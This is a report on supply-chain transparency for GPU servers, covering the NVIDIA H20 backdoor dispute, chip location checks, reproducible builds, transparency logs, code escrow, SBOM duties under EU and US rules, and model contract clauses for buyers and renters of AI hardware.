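In SolarWinds, XZ Utils and the certificate theft, an outsider abused the supplier's position. A supplier could also add a hidden function itself, perhaps because its government required it to. China raised this suspicion about the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits.

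The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator said US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It also said US AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the H20 chip's "backdoor security risks". Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that it also told the company to submit proof.

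An NVIDIA spokesperson immediately denied the allegation, telling the Associated Press that the company's chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). NVIDIA's later post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

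Chinese state media were not satisfied, and the *People's Daily* demanded "convincing security proofs". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, said a hardware backdoor in NVIDIA's chips could allow remote shutdown, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Beijing says Nvidia’s H20 chips not safe for China* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work.

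The evidence on both sides was thin. The regulator relied on what US politicians wanted and what unnamed experts thought possible. Its statement did not identify a circuit, a firmware file or a test result. NVIDIA's post gave good reasons for a chip maker not to build a kill switch, but included no design documents, source code or outside review to show that the H20 lacked one.

The suspicion had some basis in American proposals. US Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, had told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into NVIDIA's products. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. This shows that some lawmakers wanted such controls and thought tracking was feasible, but it is not evidence that an H20 contained a shutdown function.

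A perfect SBOM for the H20's firmware would not have resolved the dispute. NVIDIA could have listed every library, and the regulator could still have asked what NVIDIA's own code does. If the alleged function was in the chip's circuits, a list of software would not cover it.

### Location checking since the dispute

The Chip Security Act, which eight US lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require makers of advanced AI chips to provide a way to verify where exported chips are (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). The draft does not require a kill switch. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process and leaves features that would slow chips down for later study.

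The strictest option under the bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), is a "ping-based" check. A common design for such a check measures how long a chip takes to answer:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a key that cannot leave the chip and sends it back.
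3. The server measures the round trip and calculates the greatest possible distance.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the round trip covers the distance twice:

greatest distance in km ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply after 8 milliseconds means the chip is within about 800 kilometres. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Using several servers can narrow the area where the chip could be.

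Much of this resembles attestation, in which an H100 already signs a fresh random number with its own key. Location checks may therefore not need a separate "tracking" component, and a buyer could search the SBOM of a system capable of them without finding one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100s.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, publicly called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements. They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a reporter's request for confirmation, so the claim rests on Foster's account. The bill was then one of three chip-security measures being considered for the Senate's annual defence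 bill.

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced its own optional software for monitoring fleets of GPUs, and repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The product, Fleet Intelligence, runs an agent (a small monitoring program) on each server and sends data to NVIDIA's cloud service.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the US Commerce Department uses the records in audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs.

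None of this contradicts NVIDIA's 2025 denial, because the company announced the tool openly and it is software on the host, not a hidden circuit. But in 2025 NVIDIA defended "optional software features, controlled by the user" as the acceptable alternative to hardware controls, and the software is no longer optional for these cloud companies. A buyer who relied on the earlier position was relying on a policy that could change, and an SBOM cannot record such a policy.

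The agent is easier to check than the firmware. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code and says the agent only reads data and cannot change the host's configuration. An operator can write sample output to a local file to see what the agent collects, but can't inspect the cloud service that receives the data in the same way. The tool's attestation feature works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, so it would not cover an H20, which is from the older Hopper generation.

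### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file, bit for bit. Most builds are not reproducible by default, because compilers and packaging tools insert things like the current time or the name of the build folder. Developers have to remove or fix these values first. The check then works as follows:

1. The maker publishes or shares the source code, the exact tool versions and the build instructions.
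2. Two or more parties build the software on separate machines.
3. Each party removes the maker's signature from the released file, since only the maker can produce it.
4. They compare hashes. A difference means that something other than the agreed source and tools affected one of the builds.

Rebuilding Orion from source and comparing the result with the shipped file could well have exposed the SolarWinds attack. The source repository was clean, so an auditor using a clean machine would have produced a file without the Sunburst backdoor. Rebuilding would not have caught the XZ Utils backdoor if everyone had started from the same release archive, because every build would have included it. Comparing the archive with the public repository would have revealed the extra script.

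The check also depends on a compiler that has not been tampered with. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor to the login program, and adds the code that does this to any new copy of the compiler. The source code of both programs can be clean. If every party in a reproducible build uses that compiler, their files match and all contain the backdoor.

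David A. Wheeler developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final file is identical to the one the suspect compiler makes from its own source, the suspect compiler matches its source, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trick.

Buyers cannot do any of this themselves with NVIDIA's GSP firmware or VBIOS, because the source is closed. A maker could let an auditor rebuild closed firmware under a confidentiality agreement, and buyers should ask NVIDIA and AMD whether they would allow this.

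Closed parts limit what a rebuild can show, even for open boot firmware. Someone could rebuild the coreboot portion of 3mdeb's Dasharo image and compare it with the release. For the 82 AMD files in that SBOM, the rebuild would copy in the same closed files, so a perfect match would not show what those files do.

### Public logs of released binaries

A maker can also publish the hash of every firmware release in a log from which it cannot secretly remove entries. This practice, called binary transparency, makes it hard to send one customer a special version, because that version's hash would either be missing from the log or be visible to everyone.

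These logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree. The log hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, called the root:

parent = H(left child, right child)

Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that a release is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the customer recalculates the root. This proof needs about log₂ n hashes for a log of n entries, or about 20 for a million releases. A second kind of proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

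Such a log could have limited the damage from the stolen NVIDIA certificates. If Windows had required proof that each driver was in NVIDIA's log, a thief with a stolen certificate would also have needed to add an entry, which NVIDIA's staff could have noticed. The log would not have stopped SolarWinds from distributing Sunburst, because the company believed the release was genuine and would have logged it.

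Somebody has to watch the log for this to work. The log's operator could also show one customer a different tree than everyone else, so customers or independent witnesses need to compare the root hashes they receive.

Apple, which makes AI chips, does this, though it does not sell the servers. Its Private Cloud Compute service, announced in 2024, runs AI requests from iPhones on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple promised to log every production release and publish the software images for researchers, including readable copies of its bootloader and security processor firmware. An iPhone sends a request only to servers that prove through attestation that they run a logged release.

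The remaining assumption is that the chip itself has no backdoor. A server's chip produces the attestation, so a chip with a hidden circuit could report that it is running the logged firmware while doing something else. Apple designs the chip, runs the servers and operates the log, and none of these records lets an outsider inspect the circuits.

NVIDIA's public manifest service has some of the same value, but a signed manifest does not prove that NVIDIA has kept a permanent public record of every release. Buyers should ask NVIDIA, AMD and other accelerator makers whether they keep such a record for firmware, and who besides the maker checks it.

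### Source review

The most direct way to look for a backdoor is to read the code. A reviewer could have found Sunburst if someone had preserved the altered file, and might find a secret command in GPU firmware. OCP's S.A.F.E. programme offers such reviews for firmware, and AMD prototyped a report for the MI300X.

Reviewers can miss a backdoor that looks like ordinary code. In 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had added unauthorised code to its firewall software. One addition was a master password written to look like one of the formatting strings for error messages, which are common in C programs. An attacker can also plant a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, such as a missing length check. Even a reviewer who finds the flaw may not be able to tell whether it was deliberate.

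Years of review in Britain found serious engineering defects in telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. A centre funded by Huawei, and overseen by a board with British government members, began examining the equipment in 2010. The board's 2019 report described 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL in the software for one mobile base station. Britain's cybersecurity agency did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state.

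The reviewers also struggled for years to show that the source code they read produced the software on British networks. Their findings were useful for judging Huawei's engineering, but a source code review is weak evidence about a product when nobody can show that the product was built from that code. A reproducible build would show this, so a buyer learns more from a review and a reproducible build together than from either alone.

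A review is still reliable only if the reviewer is competent and independent and has seen all the code. Certificates for other purposes are no substitute. NVIDIA's *Security and Compliance* page lists outside programmes, including a questionnaire for cloud providers and two programmes on the security of shipped goods, India's AEO and the US CTPAT. These may be useful, but none of the three involves reading GPU firmware.

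### Code escrow

In code escrow, the maker deposits its source code with a neutral company, which gives the customer access if an agreed event occurs, usually the maker's bankruptcy or the end of support. This differs from the key escrow system behind the Clipper Chip, which stored copies of encryption keys so that the government could read messages.

Escrow does little to detect a backdoor while the deposit stays sealed. It could help after an incident if the agreement lists a suspected backdoor as a reason to release the code. An investigator could then examine the source for the exact version in question, even if the maker had gone out of business or refused to cooperate.

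The customer has to assume that the deposit is complete and matches the product, unless the escrow company tests this by building the software when the deposit arrives and comparing the result with the released file. For GPU firmware, the deposit would need to include the compiler, build settings and any closed code from other suppliers. A buyer should ask accelerator makers whether they accept escrow and whether it includes firmware, because a deposit of "the driver" might contain only the code that runs on the host.

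Escrowed source code would not necessarily let the customer repair a GPU. If the customer removed a backdoor and rebuilt the firmware, the GPU's secure boot would reject the new firmware because it lacked NVIDIA's signature. NVIDIA, or someone who had inherited its signing key, would still have to sign it.

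## What do laws and public guidance entitle a buyer to?

As of December 2026, a company that buys a GPU server has no general legal right to an SBOM for it in either the EU or the United States. From December 2027, EU law will oblige makers to draw up SBOMs, but not to give customers a copy. US federal agencies can ask for SBOMs in their contracts. CISA, the G7 and the German and Indian cybersecurity agencies have published guidance on what a good SBOM contains, but none of it obliges a private supplier to provide one.

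### Process rules in the 2026 minimum elements

Besides the 17 data fields, the July 2026 minimum elements include rules for making, correcting and delivering SBOMs. CISA says the document does "not create new requirements", so a buyer can quote these rules to a supplier but cannot enforce them without a contract.

The coverage rule has changed most since 2021. The first edition called only for top-level dependencies, the components a product uses directly. The new one calls for every component, including indirect dependencies. It also contains the sentence "There is no minimum depth", which a supplier could quote to defend a short list. In context, though, the sentence seems to mean that no particular depth is enough.

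CISA's document also covers copied code, which SBOM generators handled worst. A footnote calls such code "effectively a dependency" and suggests listing it as if it were the maker's own modified version of the original project. On that reading, the SBOM for the GSP firmware should include Mbed TLS, even though Mbed TLS no longer has its own file. This helps a buyer more than the file-based definition from Germany's BSI, which co-authored CISA's document. But the footnote says only that an SBOM author "may" list copied code this way.

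Makers should issue a new SBOM for each new software version or update, and a revised SBOM when they find errors or learn more about a component. One driver release could therefore have several SBOMs.

SBOM authors should mark each missing value as unknown or withheld, and should have a process for answering questions about withheld security information. If NVIDIA marked the version of Mbed TLS in its firmware as withheld, a buyer could ask to see it under a confidentiality agreement. It would be more worrying if NVIDIA marked the version as unknown, because NVIDIA could not tell which of the library's flaws affect its firmware. CISA says customers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential component data.

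Suppliers may limit who receives an SBOM, but the limits should not stop an authorised customer from loading the data into trusted security tools. A supplier that shows its SBOM on a web page but blocks downloads would not meet this expectation.

None of these rules sets a deadline. CISA wants SBOMs made available and errors corrected "promptly", and leaves the parties to decide how many days that means. It advises organisations to cover the process rules explicitly in their contracts.

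### The G7's "SBOM for AI"

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group and the EU Commission have produced SBOM guidance specifically for AI. Germany's BSI and Italy's cybersecurity agency led the working group's effort. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the guidance came out on 12 May 2026. It groups 50 pieces of information into seven clusters.

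| Cluster | Elements | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself, such as its author, version and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole, including how data moves through it |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, hash, training and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | The origin, content and sensitivity of the data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware the system runs on |
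| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security and operational measurements |

The two infrastructure elements are the only places to describe the server, from the GPU driver down. The software element lists the dependencies needed to deliver and run the AI system, and firmware is one of its six examples, along with package managers and frameworks. The hardware element links to an HBOM, a list of the physical parts in a device, but only if one already exists.

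The guidance recommends listing a model's version, producer, hash and hash algorithm, so a customer could check that a file of weights is the one in the SBOM. The infrastructure cluster has no such fields for a VBIOS. The working group says its elements add to the general minimum elements for SBOMs, so a buyer could argue that each firmware image still needs a version and a hash under CISA's rules, although both the guidance and those rules are voluntary.

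The company that writes the SBOM for an AI system will often be a model developer that rents its GPUs. It would have to get the firmware list from the cloud provider, which would have to get it from the server maker.

The working group states that its elements are not mandatory and create no standards or legislation. The French agency ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes them as what one can "reasonably" expect from an SBOM for AI. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts this voluntary guidance with parallel EU AI Act duties that will bind companies once in effect.

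### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires in an SBOM

The most important binding rule is in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. A manufacturer must identify and document the components in its product, "including by drawing up a software bill of materials". The SBOM must be in a commonly used, machine-readable format and cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies".

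That is the standard CISA abandoned in 2026. The Act does not define "top-level dependencies" either. What counts as one may depend on the product, and a minimal SBOM may reveal less about a larger product. If the product is a GPU driver, the GSP firmware could count as a top-level dependency and Mbed TLS as a dependency of the firmware. An SBOM that listed the firmware but not Mbed TLS might then satisfy the Act. If the product is a complete server, the top-level dependencies could be the GPUs, network cards and BMC firmware, and the SBOM could leave out everything inside them.

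The Commission could close this gap, because it has the power to specify the SBOM's format and contents. Other duties already cover components that the SBOM need not list. Manufacturers must take care that third-party components do not compromise the product's security, and they must handle vulnerabilities in all of its components. A manufacturer could hardly do that for Mbed TLS without recording which version it uses. A buyer can therefore reasonably suspect that the manufacturer has a fuller internal list than the Act requires.

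### Who may see the SBOM

The minimum elements describe the Act as requiring makers "to provide an SBOM as part of the technical documentation". That documentation is for regulators, so the requirement is not a promise to buyers.

| Who wants the SBOM | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale in its country | Can obtain it with a reasoned request, if it needs it to check compliance |
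| Authorities studying the EU's dependence on certain software | Can request SBOMs for a whole category of products |
| An outside body examining the product's design before sale | Receives the technical documentation |
| A company that builds the product into its own | Must receive the information it needs to comply with the Act |
| A customer | Gets access only if the maker decides to give it |
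| The public | No right to it |

The Act requires a manufacturer's user instructions to say where to find the SBOM only if the manufacturer decides to make one available to users. One of the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, adds that manufacturers should not have to make the SBOM public.

A server maker has a stronger claim to component information than its customers do. When a product is intended for integration into another, the supplier must give the integrator what it needs to meet the Act's security and documentation requirements, and the documentation includes an SBOM. A company that sells servers with NVIDIA GPUs could use this rule to ask NVIDIA about the components of the driver and firmware. It might not get a full list, because the server maker's own SBOM only has to cover the top level. A customer could ask the server maker to pass on what it receives.

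The Act also allows fines of up to €5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. A GPU maker that answered such a request with an SBOM it knew to be incomplete would risk a fine. If it sent the same SBOM to a customer, it would face only whatever liability the contract and ordinary law provide.

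Under the Act, any entity, public or private, can set additional requirements when it buys products for its own use. A GPU maker therefore cannot fairly refuse a request for a complete SBOM on the grounds that EU law requires only top-level dependencies.

Customers do get several other things from the Act, and many of them will find these more useful than an SBOM:

- The maker may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities.
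- It must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter, and state at the time of purchase when support ends.
- Security updates must be free and remain available for at least ten years.
- Once a fix is available, the maker must publish a description of the flaw and its severity.

The Act lets a maker and a business customer agree that updates for a tailor-made product need not be free, so a large cloud company that orders custom servers should check its contract for such a term.

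### Do GPUs, drivers and servers fall under the Act?

The Act's definition is broad enough to include GPUs, though it never mentions them. It applies to any software or hardware product that can be expected to connect to a device or network, and to components that a company sells separately. A GPU card, a driver and a complete server all appear to qualify. Offering a driver as a free download does not exempt it, since the Act covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge".

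Some products count as "important" and are subject to a stricter procedure for showing that they comply. The categories fit some parts of an AI server better than others.

| Part | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Network card or DPU | Important: the list includes "physical and virtual network interfaces" |
| Network switch | Important |
| GPU | Important if it counts as a microprocessor "with security-related functionalities" |
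| Software that runs containers | In the higher of the two important classes, if it fits the description of a container runtime |
| GPU driver | Covered, with no obvious category of its own |
| Complete server | Covered, but not important merely because it contains an important part |

The GPU is the hardest product to classify. A Hopper GPU has a security processor, checks firmware signatures and signs attestation reports, but people buy it for its computing power. The Act classifies products by their "core functionality", which suggests that an ordinary data centre GPU may fall outside the category. The Commission had to define the categories in more detail by December 2025. A buyer who needs a firm answer can ask the maker how it has classified the product.

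Most free and open-source projects that do not make money from their software are exempt from the Act or subject to lighter rules. Someone who downloads coreboot for free therefore cannot expect its developers to meet a manufacturer's duties. But a company that sells a server board with coreboot on it is a manufacturer and is responsible for that code too.

A company that rents an H100 by the hour gets little directly from the Act, because the Act does not cover cloud services that the product's manufacturer neither designed nor took responsibility for. A separate EU directive, NIS2, governs the security of those services. The cloud provider may be the server manufacturer's customer, but even the provider has no right to the SBOM.

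### Two identical servers, two sets of rules

The SBOM duty starts on 11 December 2027, and EU product rules generally apply to each unit rather than to the model as a whole. If a data centre in Frankfurt buys a GPU server in March 2027 and an identical one in March 2028, each newly supplied to the EU market, the maker must therefore have an SBOM only for the second.

Which rules apply to a unit depends on when its maker first supplied it in the EU. A server that a distributor had kept in a European warehouse since autumn 2027 would fall under the old rules even if the customer bought it in 2028. Buyers during the changeover should ask for the date of first supply in writing.

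An older server can come under the Act if someone substantially modifies it, meaning changes it in a way that affects its compliance or intended purpose. A firmware update could in theory qualify. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, says the Commission's final guidance of July 2026 makes routine security fixes less likely to trigger disproportionate compliance work. An ordinary VBIOS update is therefore unlikely to produce an SBOM for the owner of a 2027 server.

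That guidance is not binding, but Jones Day (2026) expects authorities and assessment bodies to consult it to interpret the Act consistently.

### The reporting duty since September 2026

The Act's reporting requirements already apply. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to report it to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

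This duty also covers products already on the market. If attackers exploited a flaw in AMI's BMC code, a server maker that used it would have to report the flaw in its own products, including ones it sold years ago. To do that in time, the maker needs to know which of its BMC images contain AMI's code. The duty therefore gives makers a reason to keep good internal component lists more than a year before the Act requires an SBOM.

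Manufacturers must also report severe incidents. The Act's example, in which someone puts malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to send out security updates, resembles the SolarWinds attack. The report goes to the authorities first. The recitals say manufacturers should tell their users about such incidents too, and about any steps the users can take.

Flaws that researchers find in good faith do not trigger the duty. Nanos and colleagues used a working exploit against GPU clouds in 2026 as a test, so their results alone would not have counted as active exploitation.

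### US federal and defence purchases

US policy has moved away from a uniform rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 led to the first edition of the minimum elements. It also called for guidance under which suppliers would give purchasers an SBOM for each product. In memorandum M-22-18 of September 2022, the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies how to apply the order. Software makers had to sign a form stating that they followed secure development practices, and an agency could also demand an SBOM, depending on how critical the software was. The memorandum's definition of software included firmware.

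So even at the height of the policy, agencies had a power to ask and suppliers had no standing duty to deliver.

In January 2025, President Biden signed Executive Order 14144, which would have strengthened the system by writing the security statements into federal contracts. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025 with Executive Order 14306. In January 2026, OMB replaced M-22-18 with M-26-05, under which each agency sets its own policy for software and hardware according to its risks. Agencies may still use the old form and write contracts that require a current SBOM on request. The new memorandum also refers them to CISA's framework for HBOMs.

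A federal buyer of GPU servers may therefore include an SBOM clause but is not required to. The policy changed direction twice in about a year, so an agency should check for a later memorandum before drafting the clause.

In August 2024, the US Army directed its programmes to require SBOMs in new software contracts. In 2025, the Defense Department announced a faster software approval route in which suppliers would submit SBOMs for review. These policies could give a defence buyer more support than a civilian agency has, but the buyer should check whether they still apply and whether they cover firmware inside purchased hardware.

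These laws and guidance give a private company no rights. It may still benefit if a supplier has already prepared an SBOM for the government, so it is worth asking. The clearest US mandate is in another industry. Since 2023, makers of connected medical devices have had to include an SBOM when they apply to the Food and Drug Administration for approval, but that SBOM also goes to a regulator rather than to buyers.

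### German and Indian guidelines

Germany's guideline, BSI TR-03183-2, is the more demanding on formats. BSI's *Technical Guideline on SBOM* (2024) describes it as "Recommended, not obligatory" and as a basis for discussion in the EU. The guideline distinguishes a "Build SBOM" from a "Delivery item SBOM". A buyer of a GPU driver would presumably want the second, since the package customers receive includes firmware files as well as the driver's own code.

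In August 2025, BSI (2025) raised the minimum versions it accepts to CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0.1. The SBOM that 3mdeb published for its server firmware in July 2026 uses CycloneDX 1.4, so it would fail BSI's guideline regardless of its contents. The format version is little indication of the list's quality, and a buyer who copies BSI's version numbers into a contract could end up rejecting the few firmware SBOMs that exist. A buyer could instead accept an older format for existing products and require the newer one for future releases.

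India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, covers hardware more directly. Its *Technical Guidelines on Bill of Materials*, which CISA lists among the international guidance on SBOMs, also cover HBOMs and bills of materials for AI and cryptography. An HBOM can show a buyer which firmware to ask about, though it does not list the firmware itself. For example, a customer who did not know that the DGX B200 contains signal retimers would have no reason to request an SBOM for the code that runs on them.

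### Should SBOMs be mandatory?

The argument for requiring SBOMs is that suppliers have had little reason to produce them voluntarily. Even the Air Force, which had more buying power than almost any company that rents or buys GPUs, had trouble collecting SBOMs. EU lawmakers give a similar reason for the Cyber Resilience Act as a whole, saying that users lack the information to choose secure products. Oddly, the Act does not entitle those users to see the SBOM.

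Government cybersecurity agencies broadly support wider use of SBOMs. Eighteen organisations set out the benefits in CISA's *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025). In the 2026 minimum elements, CISA calls SBOMs "a necessary step" but accepts that they will not resolve every supply-chain concern. An agency can support SBOMs without supporting a legal duty, and several of the agencies that signed these documents work for governments that have not imposed one.

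Critics object mainly to the burden of SBOM requirements. In M-26-05, OMB describes the earlier federal rules as burdensome and says they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. In 2022, the Information Technology Industry Council, a US trade association, had already asked OMB to discourage agencies from requiring SBOMs until they were ready to use them. That was a fair point at the time, since even a year later the Defense Department had not decided where to store the files or who should check them.

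Critics have a better argument in the accuracy tests. If a rule requires only a valid file, a very poor one can satisfy it, since some generators produce an empty SBOM without a warning when a lockfile is missing. Makers could spend money on such files, and customers could be falsely reassured by them. But this problem is as much a reason to improve the mandate, with a rule on coverage and a penalty for omissions, as a reason not to have one.

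Secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold an SBOM, because it mostly disadvantages customers who obey licences that forbid reverse engineering. Some suppliers fear that an SBOM would show attackers which known flaws to try, but an attacker can run a tool like RelicBOM on a large firmware image for about $5 and will not be deterred by such a licence. The fear is more reasonable for encrypted firmware, which outsiders cannot read. In that case, a confidentiality agreement would protect the maker and still let the customer see the list.

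*Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) introduces a November interview with Allan Friedman, who led the US government's early work on SBOMs. Friedman discusses why knowing what is inside software "is only the beginning" and what organisations should do with the data. A legal right to an SBOM would have changed little for the GPU cloud providers that Nanos and colleagues found running outdated software, because they could already read the version numbers.

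## What should a contract require, and how is the audit carried out?

Most buyers have no legal right to an SBOM, so they have to ask for one in the contract. EEI's *Model Procurement Contract Language Addressing Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk* (2026) contains clauses that US electric companies wrote for their own purchases. Hospitals and manufacturers together drafted the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Model Contract-Language for MedTech Cybersecurity* (2025) for medical devices. Both documents cover SBOMs, patches and notice of vulnerabilities. Neither has a clause on VEX, generation context, binary analysis or a device's signed measurements, so a buyer of AI servers has to add those.

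A company that owns its servers can hash the files, read the firmware versions and open the case, but one that rents GPUs often cannot see below the operating system. The renter's contract therefore has to require the provider to supply the evidence.

### Clauses for a company that buys servers

In the table, "new" means neither model has a counterpart. The rules in several rows, such as the ten-day limit, come from CISA's *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*.

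| Clause | What the buyer can then check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An SBOM with each release, for every layer down to the firmware | Whether a list exists for the exact version on a machine | CISA, with the layers named |
| The generation context, and how the supplier looks for copied code | Whether the method could have found a library such as Mbed TLS | Context from CISA, the rest new |
| Every missing value marked unknown or withheld, and answers to questions within ten business days | Which gaps the supplier could fill | CISA, with a deadline added |
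| A hash for each file, linked to the reference manifest | Whether the listed file is the one the device measures | Hash from EEI, link new |
| VEX documents with reasons and the settings they assume | Whether "not affected" holds on the buyer's own machines | New |
| Notice of exploited flaws within three business days, and of others within 30 days | The date of each notice against public records | Health Sector Coordinating Council for the first, EEI for the second |
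| Patches by fixed deadlines | Release dates against disclosure dates | EEI, with numbers filled in |
| Permission for binary analysis and for reporting the findings | The supplier's list against the file itself | Permission new, reporting adapted from EEI |
| An independent source code review of each production release | The hash in the review against the installed file | Adapted from OCP's S.O.L.I.D. rules |
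| The same duties for subcontractors | Lists for code the supplier did not write | Adapted from the Health Sector Coordinating Council |
| A remedy for each kind of failure | Whether the supplier corrected the fault, paid or took the machine back | Adapted from several models |

The wording of the SBOM clause needs the most care. EEI's version requires "a list of components and associated metadata", which a supplier could arguably satisfy with three entries: the driver, the firmware and "third-party libraries". The Health Sector Coordinating Council's stricter version covers open-source, commercial and proprietary software, gives libraries and operating systems as examples, and requires the minimum elements from the Food and Drug Administration or other guidance. A server buyer could refer to CISA's 2026 edition instead and add the words "including source code copied from other projects".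 An SBOM for the GSP firmware would then breach the contract if it omitted Mbed TLS.

No published model links an SBOM to a reference manifest. A buyer could propose this wording:

> For each firmware file in the SBOM, the supplier shall state which reference measurements the file produces, which bytes the device hashes, and which hash algorithm it uses.

With this information, the buyer could connect the SBOM's hash to the GPU's measurement, which was impossible in the earlier example, where one file had three values.

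Buyers should check the deadlines in a model contract before copying them. EEI gives contractors 30 days to pass on ordinary fixes for third-party software after the original supplier releases them. It says critical fixes must come sooner, but suggests deadlines of 30, 60 or 90 days for them. EEI's example deadlines for urgent fixes to the contractor's own products (7, 14 or 21 days) would make more sense.

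EEI also has a rule that a contractor must tell the customer within 24 hours of reporting a security incident to a state or federal agency. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must now file reports with the authorities first, and a European buyer could extend the rule to those reports.

Two of EEI's clauses deal with hidden functions. The contractor must disclose every method it knows of for bypassing authentication, and confirm in writing that it has removed any it created. It must also promise not to insert code that would disable the software. A buyer cannot verify either promise from an SBOM, but could claim for breach of contract if someone later found such a function. A public denial, such as NVIDIA's blog post on backdoors and kill switches, is unlikely to give a customer as clear a claim.

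Subcontractor clauses come in two forms. The Health Sector Coordinating Council makes the supplier responsible for its subcontractors' compliance, so the customer knows who is accountable. In a 2024 memo, the U.S. Army tells its programmes to have SBOM contract language passed on to "subcontractors at all levels", which should produce actual SBOMs. The buyer of a DGX B200 needs the second form to get an SBOM for the firmware in the Astera Labs retimers, because NVIDIA may not have one.

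### Remedies in proportion

The NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide* (2023) sets out the strictest published remedy, which is for buyers to treat devices that fail its tests as defective and return them. That is reasonable for a server whose firmware signature is invalid, but returning 500 servers because an SBOM omits one library would be excessive, and a supplier would probably refuse to sign a contract that required it.

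A graduated clause is easier to negotiate and enforce. The percentages and periods here are illustrative:

- For an omission or error in an SBOM, the supplier issues a corrected version within ten business days.
- If it misses that deadline, the buyer withholds 2% of the price until the correction arrives.
- If a machine has firmware that the supplier never released, the buyer can return it for a full refund.
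- If the supplier knowingly gave a false answer, the buyer can end the contract.

The buyer should also specify who pays for an incident. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's model contract requires the supplier to pay for notifying affected people if its negligence or breach of the agreement caused the incident. EEI's model contract requires the contractor to remove, at its own cost, any malware that came from its work. Neither clause mentions the cost of GPUs that sit idle during an investigation, which could be the largest loss for an AI company.

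### Clauses for a company that rents GPUs

The published models are less useful to a customer who rents. EEI's cloud terms mainly cover where the provider keeps the customer's data, who can access it and how the provider encrypts it. They don't mention the firmware on the provider's machines. The US Army's SBOM policy also had no guidance for cloud services "at this time", according to AFCEA's *The U.S. Army Signs Software Bill of Materials*.

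| Clause | Evidence the customer receives | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A current inventory of driver, host and firmware versions, with dated snapshots | What the provider says was running on a given day | Adapted from CISA's advice on cloud software |
| Copies of the makers' SBOMs and VEX documents | Lists for the layers the customer cannot open | Adapted from the subcontractor clauses |
| Reinstallation of the DPU's system and firmware before each handover | A log with the card's serial number, the image's hash and the time | Adapted from a recommendation by Nanos and colleagues |
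| Attestation on request, with the customer's own nonce | Signed reports from the GPUs and DPUs | New |
| Minimum software versions and a patch deadline | Version numbers, many of which the customer can read | Adapted from EEI |
| Tests of the separation between customers | Full results, which the customer may audit | Adapted from the Health Sector Coordinating Council |
| The right to test one's own environment and report the findings | The customer's own results | New |
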